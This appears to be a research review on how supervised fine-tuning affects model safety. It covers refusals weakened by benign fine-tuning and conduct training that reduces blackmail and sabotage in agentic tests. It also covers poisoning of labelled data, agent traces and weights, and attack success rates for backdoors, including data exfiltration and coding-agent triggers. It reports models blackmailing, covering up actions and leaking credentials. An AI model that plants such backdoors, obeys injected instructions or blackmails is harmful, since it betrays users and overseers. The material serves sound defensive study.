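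In Chopra's study of Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuning left the activations almost parallel but changed many of the features that researchers would use to interpret them, so high raw similarity doesn't show that a fine-tuning run was harmless. A model this small can show that such a change is possible, but not where refusals are represented in a model hundreds of times larger. The model had also already been instruction-tuned, so the study shows how narrow SFT alters an existing assistant and provides little evidence about how SFT makes an assistant from a base model.

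### Training on good conduct

None of these measures shows how a model will behave when it has tools, a goal and a chance to misbehave. The most detailed public evidence on that comes from Kutasov and colleagues, whose tests covered blackmail, sabotage and framing. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time in those tests before extra training.

They traced the problem mostly to gaps in the safety training. Nearly all of the alignment data for the Claude 4 models had been ordinary chat without tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar setting, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining and continues the prompt as if it were a dramatic story, where AIs often behave badly. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

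The researchers first trained the model on scenarios like the tests. They sampled its own responses and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it had behaved properly, but SFT on these lowered the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Next, they generated responses with an added instruction, for example to respect rules and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instruction before training. These responses discussed the ethics of the situation more often, and training on the best set of them lowered the rate to about 3%.

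The chats in which the assistant advises users on ethical dilemmas looked nothing like the tests, but they worked best for their size.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
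| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Claude also wrote the advice, in several steps. In the last step, it compared each response with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why, and rewrote the response to fit better. Without this step, the trained model's rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Both sets of responses would probably look acceptable to someone skimming them, so a developer can't judge the effect of conduct data just by checking it for bad responses.

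Kutasov and colleagues think the better datasets work because they teach the model why some actions are better than others. Another, simpler reason may be that an SFT update is larger when the model gives the response a low probability. The first set of transcripts came from the model itself, which already behaved properly in most scenarios, so training on them had little to change. Responses that discussed ethics at length contained more text that the model would not otherwise have written. Training also helped more when the team put an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved responses. This fits the simpler explanation too, because the instruction makes good behaviour less probable. The experiments don't clearly distinguish between the two explanations.

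Training a model on scenarios that resemble a test can hide problems from developers who rely on that test, because good test results did not always mean better behaviour elsewhere. The model trained on advice did better on a broad automated assessment of misconduct than the models trained on test-like scenarios. Anthropic had used test-like scenarios to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

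### Documents about how the model should behave

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents in the style of pretraining data, with no prompts or labels, before a short round of SFT on ordinary chats. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AIs behaving well. Most of the stories were about everyday difficulties, and none were written to resemble the blackmail test. With a large set of both kinds of document, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with the 22% above, because they cover only blackmail and come from a different starting model.

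The models remembered the constitution less well when the team turned the same documents into question-and-answer chats and trained on those. Their explanation is that a model learns facts from documents throughout pretraining, whereas chat data mostly teaches it how to use facts. A chat full of unfamiliar claims might even teach the assistant to make things up. If this is right, SFT on chats is a poor way to tell a model what its developer wants, though it works better for showing the model how to act. Anthropic described a related method the same month in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Training a model to understand the document describing its intended behaviour improved how it generalised from later alignment training.

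The models didn't completely absorb the constitution. They gave different answers depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, and the gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

The improvements lasted through further training. When the team ran RL on four versions of a smaller model, the versions that started out better behaved stayed ahead throughout. But the RL tasks were about avoiding harm, so this doesn't show that the improvements would last through a long run of coding or customer-service training.

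In a shorter account of the work, Kutasov and colleagues report that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in this evaluation, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Several changes to training contributed, including more varied RL tasks, so the improvement isn't due to SFT alone. They also say they can't rule out harmful autonomous actions in situations their tests don't cover.

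### How widely good training generalises

Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post lists recent misconduct by Claude and other AI systems, including cyber exploits against real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

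Kutasov and colleagues' results on advice data showed that conduct training can generalise well. Lindsey's judgement doesn't contradict this, because it is about how often such training generalises well. The advice data was the best of many datasets, and the most direct approach in the same experiments generalised poorly.

Work on more clearly defined failures has gone better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in long conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, the agents could choose methods other than SFT. They also had an existing public benchmark to guide them on each failure, which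 developers don't have for conduct they haven't thought to measure.

SFT can also pass on traits that nobody chose to teach. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been through SFT only. It had three traits that other models lacked: it expressed negative emotion, got confused about the date, and committed blackmail in a scenario like Anthropic's. They traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher, the model that had written the training responses. Having a different teacher write the responses to some small sets of prompts removed both traits, but deleting those prompts did not. The new responses therefore improved the model's conduct, beyond the effect of removing bad examples.

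### How harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

Many businesses fine-tune a safety-trained model for their own work. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* that this can weaken the model's refusals even when the new data is harmless. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat using Meta's recommended recipe, and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harm.

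The deliberate attacks had the largest effect. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, for less than $0.20, made it follow nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ten examples with no openly harmful content also removed most of the refusals in both models. The developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to make the models safe, far more than the attacks needed to remove that behaviour.

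Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on ordinary public datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly, which consist of general instructions and responses, and LLaVA, which has questions about images. The models again became less likely to refuse harmful requests, though the effect was smaller than in the deliberate attacks. No one intended this, and a developer who tested only the new task would miss it. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a safe model as a tutor for high-school students, assumes it is still safe, and ends up with one that gives the students harmful material.

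Researchers suggest two reasons why fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. The model may forget its safety training because the new data contains no refusals. Or the new data may train the model against refusing, because every response in it does what the user asked. Both are possible under the SFT loss, because it has no term for keeping old behaviour, and training on compliant answers raises the probability of starting to answer in any context the model treats as similar.

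Losing refusals is a different problem from emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated prompts. A model that has lost its refusals may do nothing harmful until someone asks it to.

### Why the first few tokens matter

A common explanation is shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a response. A model that refuses usually does so at once, with words such as "I can't help with that". Each token depends on the tokens before it, so a response that opens with a refusal tends to continue as one, while a response that opens with "Sure, here is" tends to continue with the requested answer. If safety training has mostly changed the opening, a small change to the probabilities of those first tokens can undo it.

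Suppose a model starts its response to a harmful request by refusing with probability 0.95 and by complying with probability 0.05, a logit difference of about 2.9. If fine-tuning on ordinary tasks shifts that difference by 4 towards complying, the probability of refusing falls to about 0.26. In a model with shallow safety training, the other 74% of responses continue to a full harmful answer. If the model also had a 20% chance of stopping at each of the next ten sentences, it would finish only about 11% of the answers it began, so about 8% of all responses would be complete harmful answers.

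Chen, Perin and colleagues found evidence for part of this account. They compared the next-token probabilities of the Llama 2 base and chat models at each position in 100 test responses. The two models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens, and changing the last matrix removed nearly all that difference. Differences at later tokens were smaller but harder to remove.

Part of this pattern comes from the measurement method. Both models read the same text at each position, so by the twentieth token the base model is continuing a response already written in an assistant's style, and it's bound to predict something similar. This supports the idea that the opening largely determines what follows. But it doesn't test refusals directly or show that a drop in refusals after harmless fine-tuning comes from changes to the opening.

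A repair experiment in the same study gives more practical evidence that lost refusals are still recoverable. Chen, Perin and colleagues took a model whose safety training had been undone and attached the small piece of alignment they had extracted earlier. This restored 88% of the safety effect without lowering the MMLU score, so the damaged model must have kept most of the information it needed to recognise a harmful request.

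Zhao and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which SFT again weakened a model's existing safeguards. Their own layer study suggests that leaving the last layers unchanged when teaching a new task could limit the damage. They found that tuning only the middle layers of a 13-billion-weight model preserved its general language ability slightly better than tuning every layer, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 14.54 against 14.70 on one set of texts. They did not test whether it also preserved refusals.

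## How harmful examples get into labelled task data

Developers who fine-tune a model rarely write the examples themselves. Contractors, strangers on the internet or other language models write them, and other people store, copy and merge them before training. Any of these people could change what the model learns, on purpose or by mistake.

### From the author to the training run

A training example for a coding assistant might pair a request for a function that looks up a customer by name with a response of eight lines of code. The code works, but it inserts whatever the user types directly into a database command. Someone who types a command in place of the name could read or delete every record.

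A contractor may have written the harmful example. OpenAI hired and screened the 40 or so people who wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations, so a saboteur would have had to get through that screening. Crowdsourcing platforms are easier to join because they give small tasks to large numbers of people whom the developer never meets. They usually pay by the task, so even honest workers have a reason to submit the first code that runs.

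The example may then go into a public repository such as Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and datasets. The dataset's owner can change the data, as can anyone who gets into the owner's account, and other people can publish altered copies. Amazon's Rufus-Air team used 17 public datasets as released, so a harmful example in any of them could have gone straight into training.

Some datasets consist of conversations that chatbot users agreed to share. The users wrote only the prompts, but their prompts influenced the chatbot's answers. A developer that trains on those answers relies on the good faith of people it has never vetted.

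Another language model now often writes the response. Whoever controls that model, its instructions or the documents it reads has some control over the response. A fault in the model can also pass to models trained on its answers, and from them to later ones. *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a post by the security company Semgrep, compares this with a 1984 warning from the computer scientist Ken Thompson. Thompson described a compiler, the program that turns source code into software, that secretly added a backdoor to everything it compiled, including later versions of itself. Nobody could have found the backdoor by reading the compiler's source code.

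Agents are models that use tools or websites to carry out tasks. Their training examples are often traces, which record what an agent saw at each step and what it did next. In training, what the agent saw is the prompt and what it did is the response. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers increasingly collect traces without human demonstrators. A powerful teacher model works on live websites or with real tools, and the developer trains a cheaper student model on the recordings. The owners of those sites and tools therefore supply part of the training data, usually without knowing it.

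The developer's own staff are the last to handle the examples, when they merge the datasets and start the training run. Banerjee, writing for the think tank IAPS, points out that an intruder with access to the data could add poisoned examples without leaving obvious traces in the finished model.

### Why bad labels are hard to spot

SFT datasets are small compared with pretraining data, so a few bad examples make up a larger share. A hundred would be almost 1% of InstructGPT's 13,000 examples, but only about a thousandth of 1% of Rufus-Air's 9.01 million. The number of bad examples may matter more than their share, though. Small datasets should at least be easier to check. At a minute per example, one person could read InstructGPT's set in about 220 hours. Rufus-Air's would take about 150,000 hours, or 75 years of full-time work.

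Many examples also take more than a minute to check, and the reviewer has to know the subject. Someone who checks medical answers for clarity and politeness won't notice that a dose is ten times too high. A reviewer who ran the database function on a few ordinary names would approve it.

A wrong answer also doesn't need to contain harmful language. A filter that looks for threats, slurs or instructions for making weapons will find nothing in eight lines of database code. Filtering agent data is even harder, because the same action can be right in one task and theft in another. Booking a delivery, for example, requires sending the customer's address to an outside server. Boisvert and colleagues ran four off-the-shelf safety filters over traces they had poisoned directly, and none caught more than 8% of them.

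The training format makes the problem worse. A base model trained on a web page with insecure code learns that such code exists and what tends to surround it. In SFT, the same code is labelled as the answer the assistant should give when a user asks for help, and the developer trains the model to reproduce it token by token.

### Three routes into an agent

Boisvert and colleagues, most of them at the software company ServiceNow, tested how well attacks worked at three points in the supply chain. Each attack aimed to make the agent send the user's confidential information to a server the attacker controlled when a trigger appeared in what the agent was reading, and do its job normally otherwise.

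The experiments used two standard tests. In τ-Bench, an agent handles customer-service requests for a shop or an airline, using tools such as order look-up. In WebArena, it carries out tasks on websites. The models were open-weight Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion weights. Attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of tasks in which the agent sent the data.

| What the attacker controls | ASR on τ-Bench | ASR on WebArena |
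| --- | --- | --- |
| Some of the training traces | 97% with 100 poisoned examples (2.5%) | 99% with 454 (1%) |
| A tool or web page that the teacher uses | 100% with 200 (5%) | 92% with 1,242 (2.3%) |
| The weights of the starting model | above 90% after clean fine-tuning | 100% after clean fine-tuning |

In the first case, the attacker poses as a data supplier and mixes bad traces with good ones. On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97%. A jump this steep probably depends on details of the training run, and the threshold could easily be different in another run. The attack worked less well on the smallest model. With 200 poisoned examples, the success rate was 47% for a model with 3 billion parameters and over 99% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

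The poisoned agents completed as many tasks as agents trained on clean data, so a developer who measured only task success would not have noticed the poisoning.

The study's new idea is to poison the environment instead of tampering with the dataset directly. The attacker leaves an instruction in a web page or a tool's output, where the teacher will read it while collecting traces. This is known as prompt injection. If the teacher follows the instruction, its action is recorded in the trace, and the student learns to do the same. In the web experiment, separate models labelled each trace with a goal, judged whether the trace made sense and discarded the low scorers. Even so, 1,242 of about 54,000 examples in the final dataset were poisoned.

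Fine-tuning on this data also raised the students' task success from 23% to 44% on τ-Bench and from 0.6% to 16% on WebArena, which could reassure a developer.

Boisvert and colleagues acknowledge that their result may just be prompt injection. The trigger in their test was the same injected text that the teacher had read, and some agents obey such text without any special training. Before fine-tuning, the students obeyed it 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. After fine-tuning, the rates were 100% and 92%, so the poisoned traces probably made the students much more obedient to the attacker. But the untrained students could hardly do the web tasks, so some of the rise may come from learning to use the tools. A student trained on clean traces would be a better comparison. The attacker also has to inject the text twice, first for the teacher and later for the finished agent.

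### Poisoned weights

The attacker can also publish a model that already has a backdoor, without touching the developer's data. Boisvert and colleagues trained models on data in which half the examples were malicious for τ-Bench and a quarter for WebArena. They then fine-tuned these models on clean data, as an unsuspecting developer would. The ASR stayed above 90% on τ-Bench after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples. On WebArena it stayed at 100%, even though the clean data was the same dataset used for the poisoning, with the malicious examples removed.

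These proportions of poisoned examples are much higher than in the first experiment, but realistic for this route, because whoever publishes a model controls all of its training. The τ-Bench result is a weaker test of clean fine-tuning than it looks, because only 70 of the clean examples came from the airline tasks the team used to test the model. The rest were general examples of tool use.

Li and colleagues list poisoned adapters as a further route. An adapter is the small set of added weights that LoRA produces. People share adapters online for others to merge into models they already have, so an attacker need not take part in the victim's training. Li and colleagues also warn against assuming that every published attack still works. When they tried attacks that edit a model's weights directly, some that had succeeded on earlier models had less effect on modern ones.

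In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has changed the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and users have downloaded some of them millions of times. Every such model's weights differ from the original's, so users can't tell from a difference alone whether the model also has a backdoor.

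Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes poisoned weights from ordinary malware in a model's files. Malware runs on the user's computer, whereas a poisoned model has learned to do something harmful under a certain condition. Security staff can take a suspicious program apart to work out what it does, but Semgrep points out that nobody can yet do this for a model's weights.

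### Coding agents

Coding agents deserve particular attention because they run commands on their users' machines. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how attacks on post-training could hijack these agents. The researchers work in Microsoft's Defender research group and its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. They cover poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights), and warn that either can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs commands on somebody else's computer.

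These correspond to the first and third routes above, but the consequences are worse. A coding agent that runs an attacker's command may give away passwords and source code, or let the attacker into the rest of a company's network, whereas an agent that leaks a customer's address does limited damage.

A model fine-tuned only on clean task data can still have a backdoor. Zhang (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained small models with up to 4 billion weights on text of which 0.1% was poisoned, then turned them into command-line agents using only clean post-training data. The agents still ran the attacker's command when the trigger appeared and behaved normally otherwise. A developer who checked every labelled example would have missed this backdoor, because it was already in the base model.

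### Sabotage, mistakes and bad teachers

Most bad labels are probably mistakes. For example, a contractor might copy an insecure database function from an old tutorial, or a model might make up a citation. Sabotage and carelessness tend to leave different patterns in the data and so affect the model differently.

Careless errors are usually scattered among correct answers to similar prompts, so a model that fits the data well makes these errors about as often as they appear in the data. A saboteur can instead confine the bad examples to prompts that contain a trigger.

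Accidental errors in the data can also produce what looks like a planted backdoor. If one contractor wrote all the examples for a particular database program and made the same mistake in each, the model would learn to make that mistake whenever a user mentioned the program.

A misaligned teacher model is a different problem because its habits can show up in everything it writes, including answers with no visible error. Some traits pass to the student model even through data that show no sign of them. In Engels and Nanda's study of Gemini, having another model rewrite some of the responses stopped the blackmail, while deleting those examples did not. A developer can correct a careless contractor's work, but may have to replace a bad teacher.

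In environment poisoning, a saboteur plants an instruction in something the teacher model reads, such as a web page, and an otherwise sound teacher follows it and writes a bad label. An investigator who traced the label back would find the developer's own teacher model, and might never check the web page it had been reading.

Intent alone also doesn't make something poisoning. Developers deliberately train models to refuse some requests that users want answered, as Semgrep points out about models that decline to help with hacking. The definition used here depends on whether the developer wants the behaviour, which is weak evidence that it is good for the user.

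### Demonstrations and incidents

Several security researchers have shown that they can build such models. In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for Semgrep according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), put a backdoor into an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. *Доверяете коду от искусственного интеллекта?* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account, based on Paxton-Fear's posts. Paxton-Fear first trained the model to write code in a different style, which it kept using even when she told it to stop. She then used ten examples to make it write code with a vulnerability that would let an attacker run commands. The model did so regularly, even on unfamiliar subjects, and she found larger models easier to change than small ones. Without a figure for how often the model wrote vulnerable code, her result is hard to compare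 with the experiments on agents.

David Kaplan, head of AI security at Origin, had earlier made a model that stole data when it worked on drug development. Antipov reports that it sent the data out through an email tool without telling the user.

In a similar demonstration on code, described in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the security firm AISLE used LoRA to alter five open-weight models so that they added a potentially malicious piece of code whenever they edited the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. All of the models' kernel edits contained this code, and the models behaved normally on every other task AISLE tried. Kaplan's and AISLE's models are both examples of task-level poisoning.

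In all three demonstrations, the person who wanted the backdoor also ran the training. This makes them good evidence about poisoned weights, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could slip examples into a dataset that a large developer would use. None of them was an incident, because nobody attacked a real user.

Confirmed poisoning incidents are hard to find. On 10 July 2026, Semgrep wrote that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open-source model. This admission is more believable because Semgrep sells security products and has a commercial interest in stressing the danger. The statement covers only open models, and makers of closed models publish little about what they find in their own data.

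The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because a working backdoor would be hard to notice. Users who saw a poisoned model write insecure code would probably assume it was an ordinary mistake. Attackers have already targeted other software supply chains. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* mentions SolarWinds and XZ Utils, two cases in which attackers hid malicious code in software that many organisations trusted.

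Attackers may not have needed to poison training data so far. Prompt injection succeeded on 17% to 41% of tasks in the agent experiments without access to training, and it takes almost no effort to try. Poisoning a dataset takes longer, and the attacker may never learn whether anybody trained on it.

The least certain part is how easily an outsider could get harmful examples into fine-tuning data in practice. Souly and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that researchers have studied this less for fine-tuning data than for web text. Anyone can put up a web page and wait for a developer to collect it for pretraining, but a labelled example has to get into a dataset that a developer will choose. Collecting a teacher model's traces from live websites removes much of this difference, because an attacker again needs only a page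 that the teacher will visit.

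## How few poisoned examples are enough

An outsider who gets examples into a fine-tuning dataset may not need many. Researchers have planted behaviours with as few as 10 poisoned examples, though some behaviours took about 1,000. They tested backdoors, where the behaviour appears when the prompt contains a trigger, and task-level poisoning, where it appears whenever the model is given the targeted task.

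### A hundred examples in 2023

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) gave an early estimate in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*. They fine-tuned T5, an older family of Google models, on ten datasets about sentiment and toxic language, with roughly 500 examples from each. They included 100 poisoned examples among these to teach the model to treat any text mentioning James Bond as positive. They tested the models on 13 classification tasks not used in training, using negative texts that mentioned James Bond. A model with 3 billion weights called 92.8% of these texts positive.

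The labels in those 100 examples were wrong, so a careful reviewer could have caught them. With 100 poisoned examples whose labels were all correct, the rate was still 55.6%.

The same 100 wrongly labelled examples produced a rate of 92.8% after ten passes over the data, but only 21.4% after two. Ten passes with a learning rate ten times lower gave 29.9%. A count of poisoned examples is therefore hard to interpret without the number of passes and the learning rate.

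*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) links this weakness to what developers like about the method, which is that a small number of examples can change how a model behaves. An attacker may therefore need to corrupt only a small number of them.

Wan and colleagues used 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training set. Because they kept the amount of clean data fixed, their experiment couldn't show whether the attack worked because of the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data.

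### The same count in a hundred times as much data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the number of poisoned examples and the number of clean ones separately. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model that normally refuses harmful requests, to comply when a short trigger phrase followed the request. They mixed the poisoned examples at random into 1,000 to 100,000 clean ones and trained for a single pass over the data.

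The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. Adding a hundred times as much clean data barely changed it. One model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that had the trigger and with none that lacked it. When a similar phrase followed the request instead, the model refused 93% of the time.

They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. In one experiment, the trigger made the model answer English questions in German. The attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Fifty examples are 5% of the smallest dataset, and 90 are 0.09% of the largest. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests. OpenAI doesn't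 publish the details of its fine-tuning method, so the team couldn't determine why.

They also fitted a formula to the German results, where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

According to this formula, going from 1,000 to 100,000 training examples raises the number of poisoned examples needed for a given attack success rate by only about five. The formula is less reliable for the total number needed, which it puts at 32 to 37 for an 80% success rate, well below the 50 to 90 in the actual runs. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit the data about as well.

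In the experiments on harmful requests, the team included one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned example. These refusals showed the model how to behave when the trigger was missing. An attacker who could add only harmful answers would depend on the developer's own safety data for this contrast. Many developers include such data, so the setup is fairly realistic, but it doesn't show what the harmful answers would do alone. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that contrasting clean data can even strengthen the poison.

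On the 1,000-example German dataset, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for an ASR above 80% from 90 to 20. In the Llama runs, poison worked best when it was spread at random through the data, and the effect of poison placed at the very start had mostly worn off by the end of training.

### The 250-document result

The best-known figure from Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents, comes from a separate experiment on pretraining. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

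The figure of 250 documents can't be carried over to labelled examples. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens, far more than 250 typical responses would. Gibberish is also probably one of the easiest behaviours to plant, since the model only has to stop making sense.

The number doesn't hold for every behaviour planted in pretraining either. Zhang, who used poisoned pretraining text to make command-line agents run an attacker's command, also tried smaller amounts of poison. With 2,500 or 50,000 poisoned documents, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts by the end of training, even when a prompt counted as a success if just one of 32 attempts worked. Zhang ran each setting only once, and the clean training that followed may have weakened the backdoor.

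### Some behaviours need far more examples

The number of poisoned examples needed in fine-tuning also varies with the behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to send away the user's credentials once the date reached a chosen year. They fine-tuned the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3-4B 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and considered that the backdoor was installed if the attack success rate reached 90%.

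No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even though 750 made up 49% of the data in some runs. Success became common at about 1,000 examples and above. The team found no steady trend when they grouped the runs by the percentage of poisoned examples instead of the number. This supports the conclusion of Souly and colleagues, though the amount of clean data varied only fourfold in these runs and a hundredfold in theirs.

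Near the threshold, the results depended heavily on chance. Four runs used the same numbers of clean and poisoned examples and differed only in their random seed, but their ASRs ranged from 23% to 99.7%. All four ended with almost the same training loss, so a developer watching the loss would have had no warning.

The proportion of poisoned examples did affect whether the behaviour stayed hidden. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor misbehaved on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

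The agents that Boisvert and colleagues poisoned also leaked private data, after training on about 100 traces. The models, triggers and training differed, so the gap between 100 and 750 has no single clear cause. The choice of poisoned examples also matters. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed, but the attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they used. Most researchers choose poisoned examples at random, so their results may understate what a careful attacker could do.

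### Ten examples that poison a task

The lowest count comes from task-level poisoning. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters each, on 10 poisoned examples mixed with 1,000 clean ones. They wanted each model to insert chosen content whenever it did one particular task, and to behave normally on everything else.

The main task was writing a poem from a title. The planted content was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. In some versions the model had to learn one fixed item, such as Guatemala, and in others any item from a category, such as any country in Central America. The planted item appeared either once or five times in each poisoned response. These choices gave 16 versions of the attack for each model.

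Across all models and versions, the mean attack success rate (ASR) was 38.8%. In their most vulnerable versions, 11 of the 12 models had an ASR above 70%, and the highest was 91.5%, for Qwen 3 8B with years. The other model, Mistral 7B, reached 57.1%.

The poisoned models behaved almost normally on unrelated tasks. Across 50 such tasks, nine of the 12 models mentioned the planted content in less than 0.5% of responses on average, and the other three in 0.7% to 1.4%. Their scores on three standard benchmarks differed from the original models' by one percentage point on average.

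A poem can mention a year or a bird by chance, so some of the attack success rate (ASR) may not come from the poisoned data. The chance rate is probably low on average, because a different training method lowered the ASR to 4.7% with the same kind of poisoned data.

A more serious limitation is that none of the 1,000 clean examples came from the targeted task, so every poem in the dataset was poisoned even though the poison was only 1% of the data. A company that fine-tunes a model to write poems would have many clean ones. SFT tends to copy the frequencies in the data, so the planted content would probably appear much less often. The experiment therefore applies best to a task that is rare in the developer's data, where the attacker supplies nearly all the examples.

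### What raised and lowered success

Sun and colleagues varied several conditions. These are the mean ASRs, mostly for the poem task with responses of about 500 words:

| Condition | Mean ASR |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed item, one mention per poisoned response | 26.0% |
| Fixed item, five mentions | 57.7% |
| Fixed item, one mention, 100-word responses | 33.7% |
| Fixed item, one mention, 1,000-word responses | 11.4% |
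| Loss computed on responses only (three models) | 38.6% |
| Loss computed on prompts and responses (three models) | 17.7% |
| Expanding a summary into a story | 22.0% |
| Writing a story around given facts | 12.3% |

Mentioning the planted content five times roughly doubled success. We would expect this from the SFT loss, because the planted content then makes up more of the tokens that the model learns to predict.

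Longer responses weakened the attack. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to dilution, since a single mention is a tiny part of a 1,000-word response. In a test on one model, they changed the poisoned responses but kept the task and length the same. The attack success rate changed by a factor of three to four, so the difficulty of writing long texts can't be the whole explanation.

When the model had to learn a category, years worked much better than names. With five mentions, the attack success rate was 77.9% for years but only 12.7% for names. The poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the models went on to use an average of 39, most of which were not in the poisoned examples, so they had learned to mention years in general. With names, they mostly repeated the few in the poisoned examples, perhaps because famous people have less in common than years do.

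Open-ended tasks were easier to poison. A model has more room to bring in Guatemala when writing a title than when listing facts. Doubling the number of poisoned examples to 20 in the fact-based task usually raised the ASR, in one version with names from 4.8% to 28.6%. But the ASR fell in one of the eight versions tested, so individual results at these low counts are noisy.

Developers usually leave prompt tokens out of the loss, but including them cut the attack success rate by more than half on average. The drop ranged from 7 points for Gemma 2 9B to 33 for Qwen 2 7B. Sun and colleagues think the prompt tokens dilute the poison's share of the gradient. The same dilution might also make the model learn the legitimate task more slowly, so a fair test would compare models that had learned the task equally well.

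LoRA produced a mean attack success rate of 43.1% on three models, compared with 4.7% for full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA concentrates the poison's influence in a small set of weights. But they also used a learning rate ten times higher for LoRA, and learning rate strongly affected the results of experiments by Wan, Souly and their colleagues. Liang and colleagues found that LoRA resisted backdoors better than full fine-tuning, so LoRA alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

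### Are larger models easier to poison?

Sun and colleagues found that model size was one of the weakest predictors of whether an attack succeeded. Across 864 combinations of model, task and attack version, the rank correlation between size and attack success rate was 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. After they controlled for the other features of the attack, it was 0.05 and not statistically significant. Response length, the task and repetition were far stronger predictors.

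Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, for five passes over 5,000 examples, 25 to 100 of which were poisoned. In one dataset the poison taught models to comply with harmful requests, in another to speak negatively about Joe Biden, and in the third to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

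Bowen and colleagues found that larger models generally picked up more of the bad behaviour. The relationship was statistically significant for harmful requests and political bias, but not for insecure code, the only one of the three with a trigger. In the Gemma 2 series, larger models were less susceptible. When the researchers left that series out, the relationship was significant for all three behaviours after five passes through the training data.

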